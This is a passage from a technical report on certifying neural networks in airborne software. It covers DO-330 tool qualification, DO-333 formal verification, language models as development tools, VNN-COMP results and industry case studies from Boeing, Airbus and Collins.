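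People could check the labels instead, which is practical for the 500 images the runway sign team used but not for 100,000. If reviewers check 300 randomly chosen labels and find no mistakes, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the labels are wrong. In a set of 100,000, that could still leave nearly 1,000 wrong labels, and they may all be for the same rare kind of sign.

### Extending the criteria to data and training

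*Tool Qualification Aspects in ML-Based Airborne Systems Development* (Dmitriev, Kaakai and colleagues, 2023) reviews how DO-330 and DO-200B classify tools and compares this with the steps of machine learning. It proposes extending the qualification criteria to tools for data management and model training, with the aim of mitigating some known verification gaps, such as traceability and coverage.

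DO-200B is the standard for processing aeronautical data, such as the navigation database in a flight management system. Companies that follow it define requirements for data quality, data processing and quality management. For example, a supplier that receives a runway's coordinates and converts them to another format before passing them on would have to show that the conversion did not corrupt them. But *Ensuring Dataset Quality for Machine Learning Certification* (2020) stresses that compliance does not establish anything about the data themselves, and that the standard does not directly apply to machine learning. The standard's methods would suit programs that resize images, remove duplicates or divide images between training and testing, but they would not reveal that the dataset has no images of signs in fog.

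The main argument for qualifying a training tool is an analogy with code generators. When a qualified generator produces code from a block diagram, no one has to trace each line back to the diagram, because the tool's translation rules link the two. A qualified training tool might likewise link the weights to the data, so no one would have to explain individual weights.

Training tools differ from code generators in their operational requirements. A code generator's input determines the correct output, but the user of a training tool could write at least three kinds of requirement.

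The user could require the tool to run a specified training algorithm on specified data with specified settings. Testers can check this requirement, and doing so would catch faults such as a wrongly calculated gradient (the direction in which to adjust the weights) or a program that saves weights from the wrong training run. But the tool can meet the requirement and still produce a bad network.

In the two-neuron example, the second neuron should compute max(0, x₁ − x₀). Suppose the inputs are never negative, and in every training example x₀ is at least 1.5 times x₁. The correct output is then always zero. A neuron that computes max(0, 1.5x₁ − x₀) also returns zero on all of these examples, so its training error is zero, and even a flawless training tool that reached these weights would leave them unchanged. If the test examples came from the same source, the network would pass the tests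 too, but still fail on an input such as x₀ = 1, x₁ = 2.

The user could instead require the trainer to produce networks that detect more than 95% of signs. No training tool can achieve this with every dataset, so engineers would have to test each network it produced. Those tests would then provide the evidence that the network meets the requirement, and qualifying the trainer would add little.

A requirement that the trained network have no unintended behaviour would address the coverage problem directly, but nobody knows how to test either the trainer or the network for that.

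The applicant can therefore require only that the training tool run the algorithm correctly, and validation limits the credit to what that requirement supports. Meeting it can establish that particular weights came from particular data by a known procedure, which helps in investigating a fault or reproducing a model and meets part of the purpose of traceability. It does not show that the weights implement the requirements, and it does not contribute to coverage.

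Bezzecchi and colleagues report that, under EASA's objective LM-03, applicants must identify the training environment, including its hardware and software libraries, but need to qualify it only if they claim credit for it. They would claim credit, for example, if they argued that the training process reliably produces a safe model. EASA prefers applicants to rely on the training environment as little as possible and to concentrate on the frozen model. This approach resembles the treatment of compilers and fits the FAA's wish to judge the deployed model.

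The weakness of this approach is that engineers can't verify a network as thoroughly as a compiled program, so some evidence about training may still be useful. But most faults in a trainer will make the network perform worse, which good tests can detect. Faults in the tools that produce the test evidence are more dangerous. If a program accidentally copies training images into the test set, the network gets a high score for images it was trained on. If the same library loads images for training and scoring and swaps red with blue in both, the network may score well and then fail when it receives correct colours on the aircraft. An applicant with a limited budget should therefore probably qualify the tools that divide, label and score the test data before spending anything on the trainer. These tools mostly fall under TQL-5, so qualifying them is also much cheaper.

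DO-330 addresses such shared faults. If an applicant wants to qualify functions of one tool at different levels, the developer must protect each function from errors in the less trusted ones. A training framework that also scores its own networks would need this protection if the applicant qualified the training part at TQL-3. Using separate programs, each with its own image loader, would be simpler.

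### Rehearsals with formal-methods tools

An applicant who uses a formal-methods tool to prove a property must likewise show that the tool is dependable. Such tools had rarely gone through qualification, so NASA's Langley Research Center, encouraged by the FAA, paid for two mock qualifications between 2014 and 2016. NASA's *Qualification of Formal Methods Tools under DO-330* describes the first, which Rockwell Collins led with the University of Iowa. The team looked for obstacles to qualifying existing tools, proposed ways around them, and then simulated the qualification of Kind 2, an open-source model checker. A model checker tries to prove that a property holds in every state a system model can reach, or finds a case where the property fails.

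Kestrel Technology led the second rehearsal, with Honeywell and the research company SIFT. According to NASA, the two-year project had three parts. The team first assessed theoretical problems that might make three categories of formal-methods tools unsound. It then simulated the qualification of two tools, Java PathFinder and CodeHawk. Java PathFinder is another model checker, and CodeHawk analyses code by calculating the ranges of values that its variables can take. Finally, the team studied how to reduce risk when engineers use several such tools in a chain, where a later tool may rely on an earlier tool's incorrect result.

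Both teams produced sample qualification documents that applicants and regulators can reuse. Because the documents came from exercises, they show what a package could look like but not that a regulator would accept it. The two multi-organisation teams worked over about two years, which suggests that a first attempt takes considerable effort, although much of that time went into research that a later applicant would not have to repeat.

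The Kind 2 project's second case study produced the most useful result for machine learning. In *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification*, Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues had the Kind 2 model checker produce a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a separate program can check. They found it feasible to qualify that program instead of Kind 2.

The fuel warning shows why checking a proof is easier than finding one. Its counter starts at zero, goes up by one after each low sample until it reaches three, and returns to zero after a normal sample. Suppose engineers want to prove that the counter never exceeds three. In a large program, the hard part is finding a statement about the variables that makes the proof work. Here the statement is that the counter is always between zero and three. Once a model checker has found it, a separate checker only has to confirm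 that it is true at the start, that every possible step keeps it true, and that it implies the desired property. The model checker can use any search method, because a bug in the search will at worst produce a certificate that the checker rejects.

A qualified checker can verify the output of an unqualified model checker, an approach DO-330 discusses in a set of questions and answers. Pothon explains that the qualified tool must cover all the objectives that apply to the output, and that the two tools must not share a cause of error, such as a faulty library. The checker needs the same qualification level as the model checker would have needed for the same credit, but it can be much smaller. It can't detect that someone translated the requirement into the wrong formula.

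Engineers could use the same arrangement for neural-network verifiers, programs that try to prove that a network's output stays within limits for a range of inputs. Suppose x₀ is at least 2 and x₁ is at most 1, and a verifier concludes that the correctly trained second neuron returns zero. Its certificate could be an instruction to subtract the first inequality from the second. The checker does so, finds that x₁ − x₀ is at most −1, and accepts the conclusion. For a network with many neurons, the verifier may have to consider a huge number of on/off patterns, and the certificate may need an entry for each group of them, in which case the checker would still be simple but would run slowly. The checker would also have to handle rounding correctly, since a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the arithmetic on the aircraft's computer.

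An applicant could also qualify a network verifier directly. For Level C this would need only TQL-5, even under criterion 2. At Levels A and B, an applicant who wanted to drop other verification because of the proofs would need TQL-4, which requires evidence from the tool's developer that a university research group may not have. Pothon suggests that the applicant can either accept TQL-5 and claim credit only for the property that the tool checks, or start at TQL-5, keep doing the other verification, and record whether it finds errors that the tool missed. A long record without such errors can support a later claim at TQL-4.

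### Language models as development tools

Programmers can also use a language model, a network trained to generate text and code, to write or check conventional airborne software. DO-330 is older than these tools, but its criteria still apply unchanged because they depend on what an applicant uses a tool for, not how the tool works.

If a language model drafts the code for the fuel warning, and engineers then review and test it as they would a colleague's work, the model needs no qualification. If the company skips the review because it trusts the model, criterion 1 applies, and at Level C the model must be qualified to TQL-3. This looks infeasible, because the developer would have to provide detailed requirements and a design for the tool, and a language model's weights are as hard to trace as any other network's.

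A language model that reviews code falls under criterion 3 and is therefore qualified at TQL-5, which requires no evidence about how the model was developed. The user still has to write operational requirements and show that the model meets them. A few tests of each rule are convincing for a conventional code checker because it applies the rule the same way everywhere. A language model may catch a violation in one file and miss it in another. If it finds all 200 errors planted by testers, it could still miss up to about 1.5% of similar errors, at 95% confidence, and the test doesn't measure how often it misses other kinds.

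That may well be better than a human reviewer. Pothon reports that the committee behind DO-330 wanted to encourage tools that are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace, which seems to favour a direct comparison with people. But the applicant has to show that the tool meets its operational requirements, so a regulator would have to accept a requirement that allows some rate of misses. The company would also need to keep using the same version of the model, because DO-330 requires an analysis of any change to a qualified tool. A supplier that updates a model online could invalidate the evidence.

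It is safer to let an unqualified language model write the code and to verify the code by means independent of the model. If the model misinterprets "three consecutive samples below 800 kg" as any three samples below 800 kg, and writes both the code and the tests, the incorrect code will pass. A person could write the tests instead, or the model could supply a proof for a small qualified checker to verify. A person would still have to compare the property in the proof with the original requirement, since the model might give a valid proof that the software counts any three samples.

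## Formal verification of neural networks as evidence under DO-333

A proof can cover every input in a range, whereas a test shows what software does with only one. DO-333 sets the conditions under which an applicant can use a proof to meet DO-178C's objectives. These conditions concern the proof, not how the software was developed, so engineers can try to apply them to a trained network.

### What DO-333 requires of a proof

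In DO-333, a formal method consists of a formal model of some part of the software and a formal analysis of that model. In *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, Brown, Delseny and colleagues describe the 2010 draft of the supplement, which sets three conditions. The model's notation must have a precise mathematical meaning. The analysis must be sound. The applicant must describe and justify every assumption, such as those about the aircraft's computer or the range of the inputs. A trained network easily meets the first condition because it consists entirely of arithmetic.

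If engineers translate a requirement from English into mathematics, someone must check that the translation is conservative, meaning that whatever is true of the formal version is also true of the original. *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (Joyce, 2011) gives the example of a power supply with three inputs, x, y and z. Either x or y can turn the power on, and z turns it off. Using a model that leaves out y, engineers could "prove" that after z the power stays off until x arrives, which is false because y can also turn it on. A conservative model without y has to allow the power to come on at any time.

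Proofs can replace many reviews of requirements, design and source code, such as checks that low-level requirements comply with high-level ones and do not contradict each other. They can't show that a derived requirement is justified, so people still have to review derived requirements.

Proofs can also replace some tests of the executable code, such as those for memory use or worst-case running time. Engineers who prove a property of the source code must show that compiling the code preserves it. According to the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *FTP1037 Formal Methods Objectives for Executable Object Code* (2020), the objectives for the executable code remain the same, but the applicant must also meet objective FM-10, which covers the use of the formal method. Brown and colleagues expected testing to remain mandatory and the main way to verify executable code. A proof relies on assumptions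 about the compiler, processor and sensors, and running the program on the real computer helps check them.

Structural coverage measures what tests have exercised, so it means little for a proof. The draft replaced it with four things to show:

- The proof covers each requirement completely, and the applicant has verified its assumptions.
- The set of requirements is complete: it gives an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
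- No output depends on an input that the requirements do not connect it to.
- Reviewers or analysts have found any code that can never run or that is switched off.

For a network, the completeness of the requirements matters most, because unwanted behaviour can go undetected in any situation they do not cover. The check on dependencies is weak, since in most networks every input can affect every output. If the applicant cannot show that the requirements are complete, the draft requires ordinary structural coverage instead. A single test can achieve this coverage for a network, so the fallback offers almost no protection in the case where an applicant is most likely to need it.

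Joyce adds that the drafters found it practical to establish coverage for a component by proof or by testing, but not by a mixture of the two. An applicant who proves some requirements of a network and tests the rest would therefore need conventional coverage.

Formal verification has a precedent in conventional code. In 2002 Airbus used a proof tool called Caveat in place of unit testing on the A380, according to Military Embedded Systems. Joyce reports that persuading the authorities was not easy, which was one reason for writing DO-333. NASA later paid for the worked examples in Cofer and Miller's *DO-333 Case Studies*, which are based on a conventional flight guidance system.

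### Proving a property of a network

In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues define neural network verification as checking whether f(x) is in Y for every x in X, where f is the network, X is a set of inputs and Y is a set of acceptable outputs. For their tool, both sets must be defined by linear constraints, such as "x₁ is between 0 and 1".

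The two neurons from the coverage example, with their inputs renamed and an output that adds them, make a small network to practise on:

```
h1 = max(0, x1 - x2)
h2 = max(0, x2 - x1)
y  = h1 + h2
```

Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and a requirement limits y to at most 1. Interval bound propagation, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a lower and an upper limit at every step. The difference x₁ − x₂ lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1. So does h₂, which means y is at most 2. This bound is correct but too loose to show whether the requirement is met. The two neurons can't both be large, because one needs x₁ to be the larger input and the other needs x₂ to be larger.

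Splitting the problem into cases fixes this. If x₁ is at least x₂, then h₂ is zero and y equals x₁ − x₂, which is at most 1. If x₂ is larger, then h₁ is zero and y equals x₂ − x₁, which is also at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the requirement holds.

Both methods are sound, meaning that neither can prove a false claim. Interval propagation is incomplete, so it returns "unknown" for some true claims, such as y ≤ 1. Case splitting is complete, so with enough time it either proves the claim or produces a counterexample. For the claim y ≤ 0.9, it would find the input x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where y is 1.

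Many leading tools first try a method between these two. For an input s between −1 and 1, the function max(0, s) never rises above the straight line (s + 1)/2. So h₁ is at most (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2. When these bounds are added, the inputs cancel out, which gives y ≤ 1 without splitting. But the bounds also allow both neurons to output 0.5 when the inputs are equal, although both actually output zero, so harder properties still need to be split into cases.

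The number of on/off patterns is the main obstacle, since 30 undecided neurons give more than a billion. Verifiers avoid checking most of them individually by ruling out whole groups at once. In the example, deciding which input is larger settles both neurons, so two cases are enough instead of four. Venus, a tool by Kouvaros and colleagues, uses a general optimisation program for this search. It describes the network with linear constraints and an on/off variable for each neuron, then adds the condition that the output lies outside Y. Any solution is a counterexample, and if no solution exists, the property holds.

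### The size of network that verifiers can handle

The first well-known case of formally verifying a neural network came from aviation. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, stores its logic in large lookup tables, and researchers trained small networks to replace them. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts that Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of such a network in 2017. Their tool, Reluplex, worked on small networks, but *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) notes that the computation it needed grew exponentially with network size.

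The ACAS Xu networks are now one of the smaller problems in VNN-COMP, an annual competition for network verifiers. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that eleven teams entered thirteen tools. The organisers set 3,618 questions about 553 networks, and each tool ran on a single rented cloud machine. A few of the problems show the range:

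| Problem | Parameters per network | Inputs | Questions | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor controller | 275 | 6 | 80 | 27 seconds |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Collins bearing life | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 | 6 minutes |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 20 minutes |

These are the sizes of the problems set, not necessarily of those solved, since a tool that runs out of time scores nothing. Parameter count alone is also a poor measure of difficulty, because a huge network with one uncertain pixel may be easier to verify than a modest one with a thousand. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) explains that some VGGNet16 problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow every pixel to change.

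Boeing's experiments with Venus included proofs about a network with some 100,000 neurons. *Bounding the Black Box* sets the limit too low when it describes proof as intractable beyond a few thousand neurons because the general problem is NP-complete. NP-completeness roughly means that no one knows a method that is fast in every case, but it describes the worst case. Still, *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* cites a comparison of collision-avoidance verifiers in which no tool was both complete and able to scale.

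VNN-COMP deducts fifteen times as many points for an incorrect answer as it awards for a correct one, but entering does not make a tool suitable for DO-333. SobolBox's developer describes that entrant's positive results as "high-confidence but unsound", which DO-333 would rule out. Developers created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. For such a tool, using a small qualified proof checker, like the one for Kind 2, would probably be easier than qualifying the verifier itself.

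### Boeing's image classifier and landing aid

Kouvaros and colleagues used Venus on two networks that Boeing had developed for a US defence research programme. One classifies objects in an aircraft's path as a vehicle, a person or something new. The team picked 20 images that this network classified correctly and used Venus to check whether the classification would stay the same if every pixel value could change by up to a given radius. The time limit was two hours per image.

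| Radius | Proved robust | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The proofs took about 40 minutes or more on average. They are also less useful than they look. Cameras commonly record brightness in steps of 1/255, or about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the network uses that scale, both of the smaller radii are less than one step, so the proofs cover hardly any images that a camera could actually produce. At the only radius larger than a step, Venus proved nothing and found counterexamples for half of the images. (The classifier was also wrong about 30% of the time, which no robustness proof would reveal.)

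Boeing's other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It takes eight numbers describing the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and another vehicle, and estimates the probability of a collision. The aircraft abandons the landing if the estimate is above 0.75. Venus finished every check of this network in under a second. In 50 safe situations, no disturbance up to the largest radius, 1.5, could raise the estimate above 0.75. In 50 situations that led to a collision, the estimate stayed above 0.75 in 48 at radii up to 0.5, but in only 45 at 1.5.

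Kouvaros and colleagues suspect that the property, rather than the network, was wrong in some of those failures, because a large enough change to the inputs can turn a collision into a safe pass. They then disturbed one input at a time and found the network most sensitive to the other vehicle's speed, which helps in deciding how accurately that speed must be measured.

Cofer reports a more ambitious check of another Boeing collision-avoidance network, using the Marabou verifier. When two aircraft fly in the same direction less than 2,750 metres apart, the network always turns its aircraft away. But it does not always do so when the other aircraft is approaching at the minimum distance. These findings resemble requirements more closely because they concern whole regions of flight instead of samples, and a pilot could understand them.

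### Bearing life and structural stress

EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* summarises a joint project with Collins Aerospace on how proofs could support learning assurance. The project studied a network that estimates the remaining useful life of mechanical bearings from sensor readings, for maintenance on the ground. EASA reports that formal and statistical methods gave concrete evidence on the network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour. It also concludes that the tools need further development to handle networks with many inputs. The project did not recommend any particular tool or method.

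Collins also contributed three networks for the same task to VNN-COMP. Kaulen and colleagues describe three kinds of property for them. Robustness properties limit how much the estimate may move when 2 to 16 of a network's 400 to 800 inputs change by 5% to 40% and the rest stay fixed. Monotonicity properties constrain how the estimate responds when inputs shift by 5% to 20% in one direction. For instance, signs of greater wear should not lengthen the estimated life. "If-then" properties require the estimate to fall in an expected range whenever the inputs fall in given ranges.

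Engineers at Collins Aerospace wanted properties that hold across the whole input space. In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini and colleagues (2023) replaced these with local properties at the test data points. They left the justification for this step to future work, but under DO-333 the applicant would have to justify it as an assumption.

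*Surrogate Neural Networks Local Stability for Aircraft Predictive Maintenance* (Ducoffe, Povéda and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment by Airbus on networks that predict stress at 81 places in an aircraft structure from 216 load values. Each load could vary by 5%, and each predicted stress had to stay within 5% too, with a fixed margin for small stresses. Of 1,000 test points, a quick search for counterexamples showed 442 to be unstable, the straight-line method proved 554 stable, and a complete verifier proved the last four stable. Running all three in sequence took 17 seconds, compared with 267 for the complete verifier alone. Training the network for longer did not make it more stable.

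The verifiers performed well in the Airbus study, but the network failed at 44% of the points. The team was working with prototypes and used the failures to identify which of the 81 outputs needed work.

### What credit these results could earn

EASA wants applicants to verify both the stability and the robustness of a trained model. Cofer explains that stability concerns small disturbances around the training data, while robustness concerns inputs near the edge of the intended operating conditions, like the abnormal inputs in DO-178C tests. Most researchers use "local robustness" for what EASA calls stability. The *MLEAP Final Report*, written for EASA by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, adds that EASA's definition of robustness also covers outliers and deliberately misleading inputs, and that other standards define the term differently.

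If the applicant treats the trained model as a design model, as in the DO-331 argument, the results might count as follows:

| Result | Objective it could support | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at test points | EASA's stability objective | Inputs between the points |
| Monotonic or bounded output over a region | Low-level requirements comply with high-level requirements; EASA's intended-behaviour objectives | Requirements that no one can formalise |
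| Safety of the aircraft and network together | System safety requirements, above DO-178C | Accuracy of the model of the aircraft |

A proof about a region of the input space fits DO-333 best because it shows that the design satisfies a stated requirement. It earns little certification credit at Level D, but at Level C it could replace some of the simulation that the runway sign project relied on. It would not make individual weights traceable to requirements.

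Proofs about the aircraft and network together are harder, because each network output changes the next input. VNN-COMP mostly excludes such proofs, and a separate competition is devoted to them (Sasaki, 2026). Kouvaros and colleagues note that the general problem is often undecidable, so tools usually check a limited number of time steps. In VNN-COMP's quadrotor problem, a second small network represents the physics of flight, so a proof holds for the real quadrotor only if that network is accurate enough.

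None of these projects reports that a regulator has granted credit for a proof about a network. EASA took part in ForMuLA as a research partner, and the evidence the FAA accepted for the cruise-level function consisted of documentation and test results. The A380 proofs did earn credit, but they were about code that people wrote from requirements.

### Missing specifications, unproved inputs and rounding

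The most basic objection to giving credit is that "recognise a runway" has no full specification, so nobody can state the property to prove. AVSI's engineers raised the same objection about recognising pedestrians. Local robustness avoids the problem by taking one correctly labelled image as given, but a network can be stable around that image and still fail to recognise a runway in another.

One response is to state requirements about the scene instead of the pixels. A VNN-COMP problem on aircraft taxiing makes this possible by joining the controller to a second network that generates the camera image. The combined network's four inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. The applicant would have to show that these represent real camera images, which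 seems at least as hard as justifying a test set.

The other reply is to use proof where a specification already exists. The ACAS Xu tables specify what the network that replaces them should do, and a conventional calculation specifies what the cruise-level function should do. Cofer therefore considers small networks with a few well-defined sensor inputs to be candidates even for Level A, but excludes networks that process images. This is the stronger reply, though it leaves runway detection without a proof.

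Even with a good specification, proofs around sampled test points can leave most of the input space unverified. Suppose a network has eight inputs, each between 0 and 1, and each proof covers a distance of 0.05 on either side of a test point in every input. One proof then covers a hundred-millionth of the input space, and a thousand proofs cover at most a hundred-thousandth. Ducoffe and colleagues acknowledge that their method guarantees nothing about the rest.

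For a network this small, engineers can cover the gaps by dividing the whole input space into boxes and proving the property in each, or by calculating how steeply the output can change. In the worked example, y can't change by more than the sum of the changes in x₁ and x₂. If grid points are 0.1 apart, each input is within 0.05 of a grid value, so y can be at most 0.1 higher anywhere than at the nearest grid point. A computer can check such a grid for eight inputs, which has about 214 million points, but not for Airbus's 216 inputs.

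For larger networks, the evidence has to be statistical. If an applicant draws 1,000 points at random from real operations and proves the network stable around all of them, it can be 95% confident that the network is unstable at fewer than 0.3% of such points. This is better evidence than 1,000 ordinary tests, because each proof also covers the inputs around its point. But the result is still probabilistic, and DO-333 calls for a proof to cover every case.

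The last objection is that many verifiers prove properties for exact real numbers, while aircraft computers round. In the worked example, if x₁ is at least x₂ and x₂ is greater than zero, then y is always less than 1 in exact arithmetic. But for x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0.00000001, a computer using 32-bit floating-point numbers rounds y up to exactly 1, so the program violates the property even though the proof is correct.

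This problem has also arisen in VNN-COMP, where the organisers used to accept counterexamples that were valid only within a small tolerance. One tool could therefore prove a property and another refute it, and both could be right under the rules. In 2026 the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs, and stopped counting counterexamples that rely on output tolerance against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

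*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) concludes that safety-critical software needs methods that are sound for floating-point numbers too. Some verifiers offer this, including PyRAT, from the French research organisation CEA, when it runs on a CPU. Engineers can also leave a margin for rounding error. If the requirement limits y to 1.01 and the proof gives a limit of 1, rounding errors in a network this small could not push y past the requirement. In a large network, engineers would have to calculate how far the errors can accumulate. The applicant would also need to verify the network in the form that runs on the aircraft, because converting the weights to a shorter number format changes the function, and a different maths library may change the rounding by adding the same numbers in a different order.
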